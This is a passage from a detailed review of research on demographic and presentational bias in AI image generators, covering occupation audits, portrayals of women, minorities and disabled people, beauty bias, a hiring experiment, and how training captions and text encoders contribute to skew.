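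The rise at Stable Diffusion XL is the least certain part of the result. Gupta and Brown generated every picture at 512 by 512 pixels, which suits the version of Stable Diffusion 2.1 they used. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025), a study of how generation settings affect bias, also ran that version at this size. But Stability AI built Stable Diffusion XL for images of about 1024 by 1024 pixels, the size Girrbach and colleagues used for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Models often produce badly cropped or distorted people at the wrong size. When DeepFace mislabels gender, it mostly labels women as men, and Gupta and Brown set it to return a label even when it couldn't find a face.

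This could easily account for some of the four-point rise between Stable Diffusion 2.1 and XL. The 50-image human check doesn't rule this out, because it covered only about a dozen pictures per model. *BiasIG* also gives evidence against the rise. It tested eight models and found that the newer ones, including XL, were fairly balanced by sex, and only Stable Diffusion 1.5 was not. The 11-point fall from XL to Stable Diffusion 3 Medium is more convincing, since both models had the same handicap.

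A different list of 20 jobs might also put the models in a different order, and some of the workforce comparisons are rough. The US statistics have no category for "babysitter", so Gupta and Brown used childcare workers. Their figure for "scientist", 48% women, covers fields that range from physics, at about 20%, to psychology, at about 75%. But the models drew women in only 1% to 18% of their pictures of scientists, which would be low even for physicists. Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew women in 22% of its pictures of social workers, who are 82% women in the US, and a slightly wrong category couldn't explain a gap of 60 points.

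Gupta and Brown also tested OpenAI's GPT-image-1 on five jobs, and 70 of its 100 pictures showed men, compared with about 84% for the open models on the same jobs. This is very weak evidence that OpenAI's model is less skewed. With only 20 pictures per job, the margin of error for each job is about plus or minus 20 points, and the pictures all came from a single prompt wording at a higher resolution. The researchers also picked the jobs where the open models' results looked most stereotyped, which would make almost any other model look better by comparison.

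### A person and nothing else

Audits of occupations can't show what a generator draws when the prompt gives no job or setting. Balestri asked two commercial models for "a person", "someone", "an individual" and "a human being", adding only the word "photorealistic". He generated 400 images per prompt with the January 2026 version of each model. Overall, OpenAI's model drew mostly men and Google's drew mostly women, but the results varied surprisingly widely between prompts.

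| Prompt | Women, OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 | Women, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image |
|---|---|---|
| A human being | 0.8% | 86.5% |
| An individual | 8.0% | 89.8% |
| A person | 36.2% | 99.0% |
| Someone | 72.5% | 99.5% |

For OpenAI's model, switching from "a human being" to "someone", which most people would treat as interchangeable, turned an almost entirely male set of images into a mostly female one. Ranked by the share of men they produce, the four phrases fall in the same order for both models, so each phrase may carry a similar association in the two systems, even though their overall gender balance is very different. Girrbach and colleagues found a similar but weaker effect in the open models, where "an individual" produced slightly more men than average and "a person" slightly more women. Their prompts also included an activity, a place, an object or a job, which probably affected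 who appeared more than the phrase did.

Balestri used DeepFace to label the pictures and doesn't report a human check of the labels. DeepFace tends to label women as men, which may have inflated the number of men in OpenAI's pictures. That error can't explain Google's result, which skews heavily toward women.

These pictures also suggest that image generators do not always default to men, contrary to a common claim. In 2022, Fraser and colleagues asked each system they tested for 24 portraits of "a person". Midjourney and Stable Diffusion tended to draw women, while DALL-E 2 tended to draw men. Stable Diffusion XL drew women in 88% of Weinmann and colleagues' portraits of "a person", but men in 81% of Gupta and Brown's pictures of people in occupations. The researchers made their pictures in different ways, but a gap this wide suggests that the model has no single default gender. Several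 systems tend to draw a woman when asked only for a portrait and a man when the prompt adds a job.

Image generators default more consistently to young people. DeepFace estimated an average age of 26.5 for the people in Google's images and 31.7 for those in OpenAI's, and few in either set were children or old people. All three systems that Fraser and colleagues tested also drew mostly young people.

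### Powerful, friendly, poor

A single adjective can change who appears. Stable Diffusion XL's portraits no longer included any women when the prompt contained "competent". Fraser and colleagues tested 16 pairs of opposite adjectives, such as powerful and powerless or friendly and unfriendly. They generated 12 portraits per adjective with each of three systems and labelled the results themselves.

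The adjectives came from a theory in social psychology that sorts stereotypes along three dimensions: agency (power and status), communion (warmth and honesty) and beliefs (from traditional to modern). The predictions to test came from surveys of North Americans, who tend, for example, to associate agency with men, older people and white people.

Combining the three dimensions, three systems and three attributes (gender, skin colour and age) gave 27 comparisons. Thirteen were statistically significant, whereas chance alone would produce one or two. Eight of the 13 matched the human stereotype and five went against it. The generators had learned some associations between traits and groups, but they were not simply copying what people say in surveys.

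The images matched the surveys most closely on gender. Midjourney drew more men for words such as "dominating" and more women for words such as "powerless". Midjourney and Stable Diffusion drew more men when prompted for unfriendly or dishonest people. Every significant gender difference matched the stereotype. DALL-E 2 had no significant differences because it drew mostly men whatever the adjective.

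The unexpected results were for skin colour and age. DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion gave "threatening" people lighter skin, although the surveys predicted darker skin. The positive adjectives often produced younger people, even where the stereotype favours older people. A few words had similar effects in all three systems: "poor" tended to produce darker-skinned men, "traditional" darker-skinned women, and "likable" younger people. Each adjective had only 12 pictures, so the results for single words are much less certain than those for whole dimensions.

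Gengler (2024), in *Sexism, Racism, and Classism*, studied how AI image generators depict power, success and beauty. She used three prompts and six generators to make 180 images, according to her 2026 book chapter on the same study. Women and people of colour were underrepresented overall, and most of the figures looked well off. In a summary in herCAREER's *Bias in AI-generated images*, she adds that men were overrepresented in the pictures of power and success, while women appeared mainly in the pictures of beauty. White people dominated all three categories, with slightly more diversity for beauty.

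If the 180 images were spread evenly, each generator produced ten per prompt, too few to rank the generators or estimate the skew in any one of them. The study is more useful as evidence that the pattern extends beyond one company. Its results also fit those of Baum and Villasenor, who got 20 pictures of "a successful person" from DALL-E 3, all of which appeared to show young white men.

### Race

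White people are the largest group in nearly every audit that labels race, but their share varies enormously.

| Generator | Prompts | White | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | 151 occupations | 43% | Klassert and colleagues |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 20 occupations | 62% | Gupta and Brown |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 151 occupations | 68% | Klassert and colleagues |
| Midjourney 6.1 | 151 occupations | 70% | Klassert and colleagues |
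| FLUX.1-dev | 151 occupations | 87% | Klassert and colleagues |
| Playground 2.5 | 151 occupations | 91% | Klassert and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | "A person" and similar | 96% | Balestri |
| GPT Image 1.5 | "A person" and similar | 97% | Balestri |

The two figures for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium are close, even though the audits used different classifiers, categories and lists of jobs. This makes it more likely that the large differences between generators are real.

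The commercial models at the bottom of the table were also the only ones whose prompts named no job, so it isn't clear how much of the near-total whiteness of their figures comes from the models and how much from the prompts. DeepFace labelled none of Google's 1,600 figures as Black or Asian, and labelled 38 of OpenAI's 1,600 as Black and six as Asian. But Google's figures for "a person" had medium skin tones on average, so human viewers might not have called all of them white.

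The racial mix also changes with the job. In Gupta and Brown's pictures, white people made up 69% of judges but only about half of construction workers and mechanics. Although engineering has higher status than those two jobs, engineers were also only about half white, largely because the models drew more Asian people in technical jobs.

Progress on gender doesn't seem to bring progress on race. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium showed a smaller share of men than version 1.5, but its share of white people rose slightly, from 57% to 62%. *BiasIG* likewise found that newer models did much worse on racial diversity than on the balance between men and women. In Luccioni and colleagues' audit, the share of DALL-E 2's pictures that resembled images of Black people stayed between 3% and 5% in every band of professions, although the real share of Black workers rose from 5% in the lowest band to 22% in the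 highest.

### What carries over from one model to another

When one of the five models that Girrbach and colleagues tested drew many women for a prompt, the others usually did too. The correlations between models were especially high for activities and occupations. However, the five models came from only two companies, so the similarity is weaker evidence of a general pattern. Larger models were not noticeably less biased than smaller ones.

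Klassert and colleagues tested five models, each from a different company, and found a similar overall pattern. With English prompts, women made up 72% of the people shown in healthcare and social services, 56% in office administration, 49% in service and hospitality, 37% in business and management, 26% in technical jobs and 14% in construction. These figures combine all five models, so the order could differ for an individual model.

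The overall balance between men and women depends much more on the model. DALL-E 3 drew about equal numbers, while Playground drew roughly 70% men when the prompt named only a job. FLUX.1-dev leaned slightly towards women, even though Girrbach and colleagues found that Flux models made most male-dominated jobs even more male. The prompts may explain some of this difference. Klassert and colleagues asked for "a photo of the face of an accountant", while Girrbach and colleagues asked for "a person working as" one. Asking for a face is closer to asking for a portrait with no other details, which often produces a woman.

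The language of the prompt also affects who appears. Masculine job titles in German, such as "Buchhalter" for an accountant, can refer to people of either sex. With these titles, more than 80% of the faces from Playground and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium were male. The Technical University of Munich (2025) reported that such generic masculine forms produced the strongest biases in its own comparison of prompts. In Klassert and colleagues' audit, German prompts also raised the share of white faces from 68% to 97% for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, but barely changed it for DALL-E 3. Audits in English may therefore not reflect what German users see.

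Someone trying an unfamiliar generator can be fairly confident that it will draw more women as nurses than as mechanics, and that most of the people it draws will be young. It is much harder to predict whether "a person" will usually be a woman, or whether 20% or 50% of doctors will be women. Companies also replace their models quickly. The most recent commercial versions in these audits date from January 2026, before OpenAI released Images 2.0 and 2.6, which may have different defaults.

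## How women, men and minority identities are portrayed

When a user asks for "a woman firefighter" and gets one, the picture can still show presentational bias, for example in the woman's pose, expression or clothes. Headcounts like those of Girrbach and colleagues don't measure this kind of bias.

### Men work and women pose

In *Strike a POSE*, Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) generated pairs of pictures with four open models, using the same seed for both pictures in a pair. One prompt asked for a realistic photograph of a man working in a certain job, and the other changed only "man" to "woman". In the researchers' examples, the male engineer works at a machine and the male vet examines a dog, while the women in the matching pictures smile or pose for the camera.

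Earlier audits mostly chose in advance which cues to look for, such as smiles or ties. Chakraborty and colleagues had a vision-language model describe each picture under eight headings, including activity, gaze, clothing and objects. They told it to write "the person" and never to infer gender or attractiveness. They then grouped recurring phrases into a list of visual features and fixed the list before comparing men with women. For every picture, the model answered yes or no to each feature. The model's own associations may still affect some answers, but separate software measured how the body leaned and whether an object was in the person's hand. This makes the results on posture and tools more trustworthy than those on expression.

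The researchers also wanted to know how much of the difference comes from the job. They compared each gap with the gap in pictures of "a man" and "a woman" that had no job in the prompt:

role-specific gap = (women − men, with the job) − (women − men, without a job)

If women look at the camera 20 percentage points more often than men in images from prompts that include no job, and 35 points more often in images from prompts for a mechanic, the role-specific gap for mechanics is 15 points.

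The posture gap appeared only when the prompt named a job, and it was wider for jobs that employ few women. Women also looked younger, relative to the men, in better-paid jobs. On a combined score for activity, gaze, body position, framing and objects, the average gap between the paired pictures ranged from 0.42 standard deviations in Stable Diffusion 2.0 to 0.83 in PixArt-Σ. If the differences follow a bell curve, the woman's picture was the more typically "female" of the two in roughly 66% to 80% of pairs. Naming a gender to counter one stereotype can therefore still produce a picture that contains others. A company that requests a woman engineer for its recruitment poster will get one, but the picture may well show her standing next to the machine instead of operating it.

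### Faces, smiles and tilted heads

*Smiling Women Pitching Down* found in 2023 that DALL-E 2 tended to draw women smiling and with their heads tilted down. Weinmann and colleagues looked for similar patterns in newer systems, using prompts that didn't mention a job. They made 1,344 portraits with DALL-E 3 (through Microsoft Bing), Midjourney 6.1 and Stable Diffusion XL. They generated half in early March 2025 and half four weeks later, so a brief change in one product is less likely to explain the result. They preregistered the study, recording their hypotheses and methods in advance.

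The first 576 portraits tested who appears. One researcher labelled the gender of every figure, and a second labelled a fifth of them independently and agreed each time. These are the shares of women, with 64 portraits behind each figure for a single system:

| Prompt | DALL-E 3 | Stable Diffusion XL | Midjourney | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 48% | 88% | 84% | 73% |
| A warm person | 45% | 81% | 88% | 71% |
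| A competent person | 28% | 0% | 42% | 23% |

Two of the researchers' three predictions failed. They expected "a person" to produce more men than women and got the opposite. They suggest that "color portrait photograph", which opened every prompt, may be associated with women. They also expected "warm" to increase the share of women, but it made almost no difference. Women already made up more than 80% of the portraits in two of the systems, which left little room for an increase, but the share didn't rise in DALL-E 3 either, where there was plenty of room. "Warm" is also ambiguous, and some portraits may show people who are physically warm, for example in a woolly hat, rather than friendly.

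"Competent" had the predicted effect in every system. The share of men roughly tripled, from 27% (51 men and 141 women) to 77% (147 men and 45 women). Weinmann and colleagues write that the word made a man nine times more likely, but nine is the ratio of the odds. Midjourney's share of women, 42%, is close enough to an even split that chance could explain the difference.

The prompts for the other 768 portraits asked for "a man" or "a woman", in equal numbers. Software located points on each face, and the researchers checked its measurements by hand on 30 images.

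| Average | Women | Men | Where the difference appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the picture filled by the face | 10% | 13% | DALL-E 3 and Midjourney |
| Curve of the lips, among people smiling | 16.6° | 14.0° | DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion XL |
| Sideways tilt of the head | 7.7° | 5.6° | DALL-E 3, and slightly in Stable Diffusion XL |

Psychologists call the difference in facial prominence face-ism. It is common in paintings, press photographs and profile pictures, and earlier research links a less prominent face to viewers paying more attention to the person's body and less to their mind. Smiling and a tilted head are cues of low dominance. All three differences are modest on average, and portraits of women and men overlap a lot. Few people would notice two degrees of tilt in a single picture, and in a random pair of one man's and one woman's portraits, the man's face would be more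 prominent about two times in three. Any effect on viewers would have to come from seeing these differences repeatedly.

The smile result is a slightly weaker test than the other two. The researchers had planned to count smiles, but in each system either almost everyone or almost no one smiled, so they measured how much the lips curved instead. The result agrees with the earlier finding on DALL-E 2. The head-tilt result is less of a replication, because the 2023 audit found heads pitched downward, while Weinmann and colleagues measured heads leaning to one side.

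How often DALL-E 3 draws people smiling, and whether its women smile more than its men, also seem to depend on the request. Everyone in its portraits smiled, but in the occupational pictures in *The Digital Mirror*, 67% of the women and 28% of the men did.

### Sexualisation

Ghosh and Caliskan (2023), in *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, found sexualised pictures by accident. They asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for front-facing photos of people from 27 countries and six continents, without mentioning clothes or bodies, and generated 50 pictures per prompt. The safety filter replaced some of the results with black squares. They then ran the pictures through a detector that gives the probability of several categories, including "neutral" and "sexy", which covers sexually explicit images short of pornography. The average "sexy" score was 0.77 for women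 from Venezuela, 0.39 for those from India and 0.16 for those from the UK.

These scores are average probabilities, so 0.77 doesn't mean that 77% of the pictures were explicit. Earlier research found that the detector misses some images that people consider sexualised, which would make the scores too low overall. The ranking of countries would be wrong only if the detector's errors varied with the women's appearance. That is possible, but Ghosh and Caliskan also examined the pictures, and the errors would have to vary greatly to produce a gap as wide as the one between Venezuela and the UK.

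Prompts that named a region also narrowed who was shown as typical. The model's pictures of "a person from Oceania" largely left out Indigenous people. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, they scored 0.77 against pictures of Australians and 0.31 against pictures of Papua New Guineans.

For *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*, Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,496 prompts about physical features, such as "a woman with narrow lips" or "a man with deep wrinkles", split equally between men, women and nonbinary people. They tested Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and F-Lite, which its developer, Freepik, trained only on images labelled safe for work. Each model generated one image directly from each prompt and another from a longer description written by a language model, for 5,984 images in total. Sixty young social media users in the UK then rated 1,200 of the images, with three people rating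 each one.

The raters put 86.5% of the generated figures in the three lightest of the six Fitzpatrick skin types and 74% in the 18 to 34 age range. They placed 22% on the more sexualised half of a six-point scale, and both models produced some nudity, including the one trained on safe images. The skin and age percentages don't measure the models' defaults, because the prompts could name features such as blue eyes or grey hair. The prompts less easily explain the sexualisation, since describing someone's nose or ears gives no reason to sexualise them.

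Dinkar and colleagues also report that raters found nonbinary people younger and more sexualised, but the detailed result covers only nonbinary figures from prompts with unflattering features, such as large ears. The researchers describe these figures as younger-looking than the women and more sexualised than women from neutral prompts.

Even the direction of this result is uncertain. The researchers used a function from the statsmodels software package that subtracts the first group's average from the second's, but they interpret each difference as the first minus the second. If their table shows the function's output unchanged, the nonbinary figures looked older and less sexualised than the women in these comparisons. Reversing the signs would also explain some strange findings, such as women from flattering prompts looking more "exaggeratedly ugly" than women from neutral ones. A table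 of each group's average rating would show which direction is correct. The overall percentages don't depend on these signs.

### Transgender, nonbinary and Two-Spirit people

*Stereotypes and Smut* (Ungless, Ross and Lauscher, 2023) was the first systematic study of these identities, but it is now mainly of historical interest because it tested DALL-E mini, DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion 1.5. The researchers put words such as "transgender", "nonbinary", "queer" and "Two-Spirit" (an identity among Indigenous North Americans) into ten templates, such as "person at a corporate event". Six people recorded what 984 of the images showed. For comparison, the researchers also used prompts that said only "woman", "man" or "person", for which the training pictures would mostly show cisgender people (those who are not transgender or nonbinary).

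Annotators found nudity, or the suggestion of it, in 14% of the images for Two-Spirit prompts and 12% of those for trans prompts, significantly more than for the plain prompts. The figure was 8% for prompts with the word "cisgender", so part of the effect may come from gender vocabulary rather than trans identity itself. Symbols or text appeared in 28% of the images for nonbinary prompts, and flags in 18% of those for "queer". The models often showed Two-Spirit people as cartoonish pairs in an approximation of traditional Indigenous dress. They often gave transgender women features that viewers usually regard as masculine, which repeats a stereotype even though some transgender women do look like that.

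Stable Diffusion's safety filter blocked pictures for "transgender" prompts more often than for any other identity. It blocked pictures for a prompt about a transgender man at a corporate event, yet let some pornographic images through. DALL-E 2 refused several prompts about a smiling trans or cisgender person stroking a dog. Such filters can remove a group from the results without improving the pictures of it that remain. The researchers also surveyed and interviewed people from these communities, who widely rejected simple rules for limiting offensive content and preferred carefully chosen training data, community involvement and the ability to customise the results.

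A later user study suggests that a model's typical person can be far from what people expect. In *I don’t see myself represented here at all*, Ghosh, Lutz and Caliskan showed 133 crowdworkers 50 Stable Diffusion pictures of "a person" and asked each worker to rank 20 of them by how closely they matched the worker's expectations. One picture was the third most typical, measured by average similarity to the others. Of the 74 people who included it, 39 ranked it last.

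The researchers also interviewed 14 users about pictures of people of their own nationality and gender. Interviewees felt underrepresented, and people from marginalised groups described most of the harm, including stereotyped and dehumanising pictures. Fourteen interviews are too few to show how common these reactions are, and Ghosh and colleagues are careful not to treat one or two people as spokespeople for a country. But the interviews add information that a detector can't supply, such as whether Egyptian women think a picture of "a woman from Egypt" looks like anyone they know.

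### Disability

The prompt "a person with a disability" is also open-ended, because most disabilities are invisible in a photograph or easy to miss. In *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models*, Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested whether generators default to one kind of disability. They made 100 pictures of "a person with a disability" with each of two generators, and 100 each of a person with mobility impairment, a blind person and a deaf person. They used CLIP to measure how much the general pictures resembled each specific set.

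| Similarity to "a person with a disability" | Stable Diffusion XL | DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mobility impairment | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Blind person | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Deaf person | 0.82 | 0.79 |

For both generators, the pictures' CLIP similarity to mobility impairment was higher than the average of the other two similarities, by about 0.09 for Stable Diffusion XL and 0.05 for DALL-E 3. CLIP also responds to colours and backgrounds, so these numbers don't measure how many of the pictures showed a wheelchair, which would have been a simpler test.

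The second half of the study looked at the mood of pictures of people with depression, bipolar disorder and anxiety disorders. A vision-language model described each picture's mood in one word, and another program sorted the words into positive, neutral and negative. It labelled 99% of Stable Diffusion XL's pictures and 88% of DALL-E 3's negative. By comparison, it labelled only 34% of Stable Diffusion XL's pictures of blind people, deaf people and people with mobility impairments negative. Few of the pictures of people with mental health conditions showed the ordinary days they also have, though a sad picture of someone with depression isn't wrong in itself.

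Human judges disagreed with the software about which generator's pictures were more negative. Three people compared pictures from the two systems side by side and picked DALL-E 3's as the more negative in 66 of 93 judgements. One judge accounted for much of this, choosing DALL-E 3 in 27 of 31 comparisons, while the other two chose it 19 and 20 times. Tian and colleagues noticed that DALL-E 3 drew richer and more detailed scenes, which can deepen the emotion. A one-word summary could easily miss that. With so few judges, the human result is tentative too, so the study gives no firm answer on which system portrays mental illness more negatively.

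### What a close reading can establish

Unlike these studies, which reduce pictures to measurements, Jääskeläinen and colleagues interpreted 180 pictures from Stable Diffusion XL and noticed things that a checklist would probably have missed. They wrote 18 short prompts, generated 20 pictures for each and picked ten of the 20 at random, so that they could not choose only the most striking ones.

The pictures of poverty all appeared to be set in the Global South, while those of wealth mostly showed white men with dollar signs and European-style furniture. Every law enforcement official was a white man, often with a US flag behind him, while the criminals were more ethnically mixed. Immigrants all had darker skin and wore clothes that looked about a century old. The prompt "a feminist" produced only women, mostly white, in pink and pastel clothes from the 1960s to the 1980s, in front of what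 looked like university buildings. In a less systematic trial, changing "nurse" to "Indian nurse" changed the face, but the hospital stayed much the same.

Pictures that departed from the usual white, able-bodied man tended to differ from him in only one characteristic. For example, the pictures of rich people included one man of colour but no women of colour, and the pictures of conservatives included one white woman.

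A reading like this can describe in detail how pictures convey a stereotype and suggest what to count next, but it can't measure how often the stereotype appears. If ten pictures of police officers include no women, the true share of women could still be as high as 28%, the upper end of the Wilson interval. The interpretation also depends on the readers. Jääskeläinen and colleagues inferred that the poor people in the pictures were in the Global South partly from their sandals, and they acknowledge that their own backgrounds influenced what they looked for. Their larger claim, that the pictures reproduce systems such as capitalism and colonialism, rests on social theory and the history of the companies involved. The pictures fit that explanation, but they would look the same if the model had simply learned from many old American photographs.

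### Attractive by default

Weinmann and colleagues noted that almost none of their portraits showed people of colour, and that nobody was overweight or visibly disabled, apart from some range of body types in Midjourney. Generated people also tend to be good-looking. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Dennison and colleagues, 2026) audited 27 generators released between 2022 and 2026, using prompts that combined a race or nationality, a sex and a job but never mentioned looks. It compared 51,300 generated faces with 89,435 photographs of real people.

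Three programs scored the faces. The two main ones were trained on people's ratings of attractiveness, and the third on labels on celebrity photos. On both main measures, 24 of the 27 generators produced faces that scored higher than the photographs. The generated faces scored an average of 1.23 standard deviations higher on one measure and 0.94 higher on the other. Among faces from prompts that specified a woman, 37% scored above the median professional fashion model.

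The generated faces' lead over photographs of real people depends heavily on which photographs are used. Most came from FairFace, a large collection of everyday pictures. Against photographs from one of the beauty-rating collections, the lead almost vanished on both main measures. But 550 US adults also rated 1,374 of the faces, and they gave higher ratings to faces from all 23 generators with enough images than to the photographs, by between 0.34 and 2.06 points on a seven-point scale.

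In all 27 generators, faces from prompts that said "White" got higher automated scores on both main measures than faces from prompts that said "Black" or "Nigerian". Nigerian faces scored lowest overall. The scoring programs may themselves be biased, especially as one of them learned only from Asian and white faces rated by people in China. To test this, Alvero and colleagues ran the same programs on the photographs. On one measure, the gap between white and Black people was 0.23 points in the photographs and 0.61 in the generated faces. On the other, it was 0.38 and 0.74. A program that always marked Black faces down by the same amount would show equal gaps, so the generators probably add to the difference. However, the test can't rule out that a program responds more strongly to the same polish on a white face.

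In the human ratings, people preferred generated faces to photographs within each of six broad racial groups, but this result doesn't show how the groups rank against each other. The evidence for the racial gaps therefore comes from the software, whose scores correlate only moderately with human ratings (0.48 to 0.61). One of the main measures fell just short of the standard the researchers had set in advance for trusting it.

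Software and human ratings also differ on whether newer generators are improving. The table shows how much higher generated faces scored than photographs. The two columns use different units, so only the trends are comparable.

| Generator | Software, in standard deviations | People, in points out of seven |
|---|---|---|
| Midjourney 6 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Midjourney 7 | 0.77 | 1.57 |
| Midjourney 8 | 0.36 | 1.62 |
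| GPT Image 1.5 | 1.15 | 2.06 |
| GPT Image 2 | 0.65 | 1.81 |
| Google's Nano Banana Pro | −0.52 | 0.37 |

According to the software, Midjourney's faces became much more ordinary between versions 6 and 8, but human raters found them more attractive. The software learned from photographs of real people, so it may fail to detect what makes the newest generated faces appealing, though the researchers didn't test that explanation. Each figure from the human raters is based on only 20 to 59 images, but people are better than software at judging what people find attractive, and their ratings show little sign that the problem is going away.

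### An experiment on hiring

Alvero and colleagues then tested whether looking at such faces changes how people judge real job candidates. They asked 570 US adults to assess applicants for a customer service role. Everyone first rated the same four candidates, so the researchers could measure how strict each person was. The participants then saw 20 more profiles, 12 of which showed the same real people to everyone. The other eight had ordinary photographs, retouched versions of those photographs or AI-generated faces, depending on the participant's group. The written qualifications stayed the same.

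People who had seen the generated faces would have invited 72.5% of the 12 real candidates to an interview, on average, compared with 77.4% for people who had seen ordinary photographs. They also rated the candidates 0.15 points lower for hireability and 0.17 points lower for trustworthiness, on seven-point scales. Retouched photographs had no such effect. The differences were small, and two of the three were only just statistically significant, but a drop of about five percentage points in interview invitations would matter to applicants if it held up in real hiring.

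The experiment doesn't show what caused the drop. The researchers had picked eight generated faces that earlier raters found very attractive, averaging 5.75 out of seven, while the real faces averaged 2.99. The generated faces also looked more polished and had a different ethnic mix. Retouching had no effect, but it was mild, and photographs as attractive as the generated faces might also have caused a drop. A typical generated face is less striking than these eight and might have a weaker effect or none.

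The experiment also did not test gender stereotypes. Each set of eight faces had four women and four men, and the researchers varied exposure to attractive generated faces. To find out whether the portrayals in this section affect how people judge women, researchers would have to show one group images of women at work and another group images of women posing, with equally attractive faces in both, and then ask both groups to assess the same real candidates.

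## Where the stereotypes enter

When a generator produces mostly men for "a photo of an engineer", the skew could have entered at any stage from the training data to the finished picture. There is good evidence that much of it starts in the training data, and that guidance, a setting that strengthens the prompt's influence, often increases it. The evidence on text encoding, attention and later tuning is less direct.

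### Training images and captions

The early versions of Stable Diffusion learned from LAION, a public collection of images and captions from the web. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) used software to find about 200 million people in one version of the collection and label their perceived gender and race. The software labeled 42% as men and 35% as women, with the rest unclear or mixed. It labeled about 28% as white, four times the share of the next largest racial group, but for more than half of the people it couldn't assign a race.

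The captions also link crime to some groups more than others. Among images whose captions contained one of 63 crime-related words, the share of men was 57% higher than in the whole collection, and the share of people labelled Middle Eastern was about three times as high.

The researchers tested whether such patterns carry over into generated pictures, using more than 2,000 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "client". For each word, they compared the share of women in the matching training images with the share in 100 pictures from Stable Diffusion. The two shares had a correlation of 0.80, which means a linear fit explained about 64% of the variation between words. The same test on race was inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with people who weren't white.

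This is a correlation, because the researchers didn't retrain the generator on rebalanced data. But the training images came first, so there is little doubt about the direction of influence. The unexplained third could come from indirect associations between words or from the model itself. A high correlation doesn't rule out amplification. If a generator turned 40% women in the training data into 30% in its output, and 20% into 10%, the training data would predict the output perfectly even though every skew had grown.

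### The amplification dispute

Some claims that generators amplify bias compare their pictures with the workforce. As *How I Met Your Bias* points out, that comparison can't show whether the model exaggerated its training data or merely copied it. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, compared Stable Diffusion with LAION directly, using this measure for each job:

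amplification = |% women in generated pictures − 50| − |% women in training pictures − 50|

A positive result means the generated pictures are further from an even split. The researchers tested 62 occupations with four prompts, making 500 pictures for each combination. Stable Diffusion 1.4 appeared to amplify the skew by 12.6 percentage points on average.

They argue that most of this gap comes from a mismatch between captions and prompts. Nearly 60% of the training captions include the person's gender, and people seem to mention it more often when it is unexpected. Captions included gender for 68% of the female mechanics but only 30% of the male ones. Many training images of female mechanics therefore have captions like "female mechanic", while the plain word "mechanic", which the test prompts use, appears mostly with images of men.

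In the researchers' example, women make up 25% of all the training pictures of engineers, but only 10% of those whose captions don't mention gender. They also make up 10% of the generated engineers. The model therefore amplifies the bias by 15 points compared with all the training pictures, but not at all compared with those whose captions, like the prompt, don't mention gender.

Captions also tend to be more specific than prompts. A "president" in a LAION caption may run a business association or a basketball team's operations, while the generator usually drew a national leader. To reduce this mismatch, Seshadri and colleagues used a language model to pick the 500 captions closest in meaning to each prompt. They also tried using the training captions as prompts.

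| Comparison for Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Average amplification, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Usual prompts, all captions that mention the job | 12.57 |
| Usual prompts, captions without a gender word | 8.66 |
| Usual prompts, captions closest in meaning | 6.76 |
| Usual prompts, both corrections | 4.35 |
| Training captions as prompts | 0.68 |
| Training captions without a gender word as prompts | 2.05 |

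About a third of the original gap remains after both corrections. The size of the remaining gap depends heavily on the wording. It is 1.1 points for "a photo of the face of" someone in a job and 8.7 points for "a portrait photo of" them. The gap nearly disappears when the prompts are training captions, though even the last two figures are larger than chance would explain. The study couldn't isolate the effect of the text encoder, CLIP, because OpenAI hasn't released CLIP's training data.

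The correction convincingly explains much of the gap, but Seshadri and colleagues left out jobs that leaned towards one gender in the training pictures and the other in the generated ones. They would exclude a job that went from 55% women to 30%, for example, so their average could miss part of the general drift towards men seen in the audit of everyday scenes.

The correction also doesn't change what users see. Someone who types "an engineer" still gets about 10% women, whether or not the model has faithfully reproduced the pictures with similar captions. The correction matters more to developers, because it suggests that rewriting captions to resemble real prompts might reduce the skew.

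### The text encoder

In *Stable Diffusion Exposed*, Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2023) traced the effect of a single gender word through the whole image generation process. They created about 73,000 sets of three prompts that were identical except for that word. Most sets used "person", "woman" and "man" in an ordinary caption, and some used a profession, as in "an ecologist", "a female ecologist" and "a male ecologist". The three images in each set started from the same seed.

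The researchers then measured whether the neutral prompt was closer to the feminine or the masculine one. They did this for the encoded text, the compressed image after noise removal and the finished picture. These are the results for one collection of captions, where 1 would mean identical:

| Stage and version | Neutral and feminine | Neutral and masculine |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded text, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.909 | 0.931 |
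| Compressed image, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.770 | 0.798 |
| Finished picture (CLIP), Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.794 | 0.808 |
| Encoded text, Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.980 | 0.982 |
| Compressed image, Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.755 | 0.782 |
| Finished picture (CLIP), Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.805 | 0.820 |

The neutral prompt was closer to the masculine one at every stage, in all three versions of Stable Diffusion and all five collections of prompts. *Revealing Gender Bias from Prompt to Image in Stable Diffusion* (2025), an extended version of the study, reports a difference in the same direction.

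Wu and colleagues conclude that the bias starts in the encoded text. That is plausible, but the gap at that stage is only 0.002 in version 2.1, and finding the same order at each stage doesn't prove that one stage causes the next. The scores also compare whole pictures, including the background, so they don't show how often the neutral prompt produced a man. The result is therefore compatible with Stable Diffusion XL drawing mostly women when asked for a portrait of "a person".

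Later work supports a role for the encoder. According to *FAIRT2V* (2026), a study of video generators, CLIP's encodings of neutral job prompts form clusters that lean towards one gender, and the strength of the lean correlates with gender shifts in the videos.

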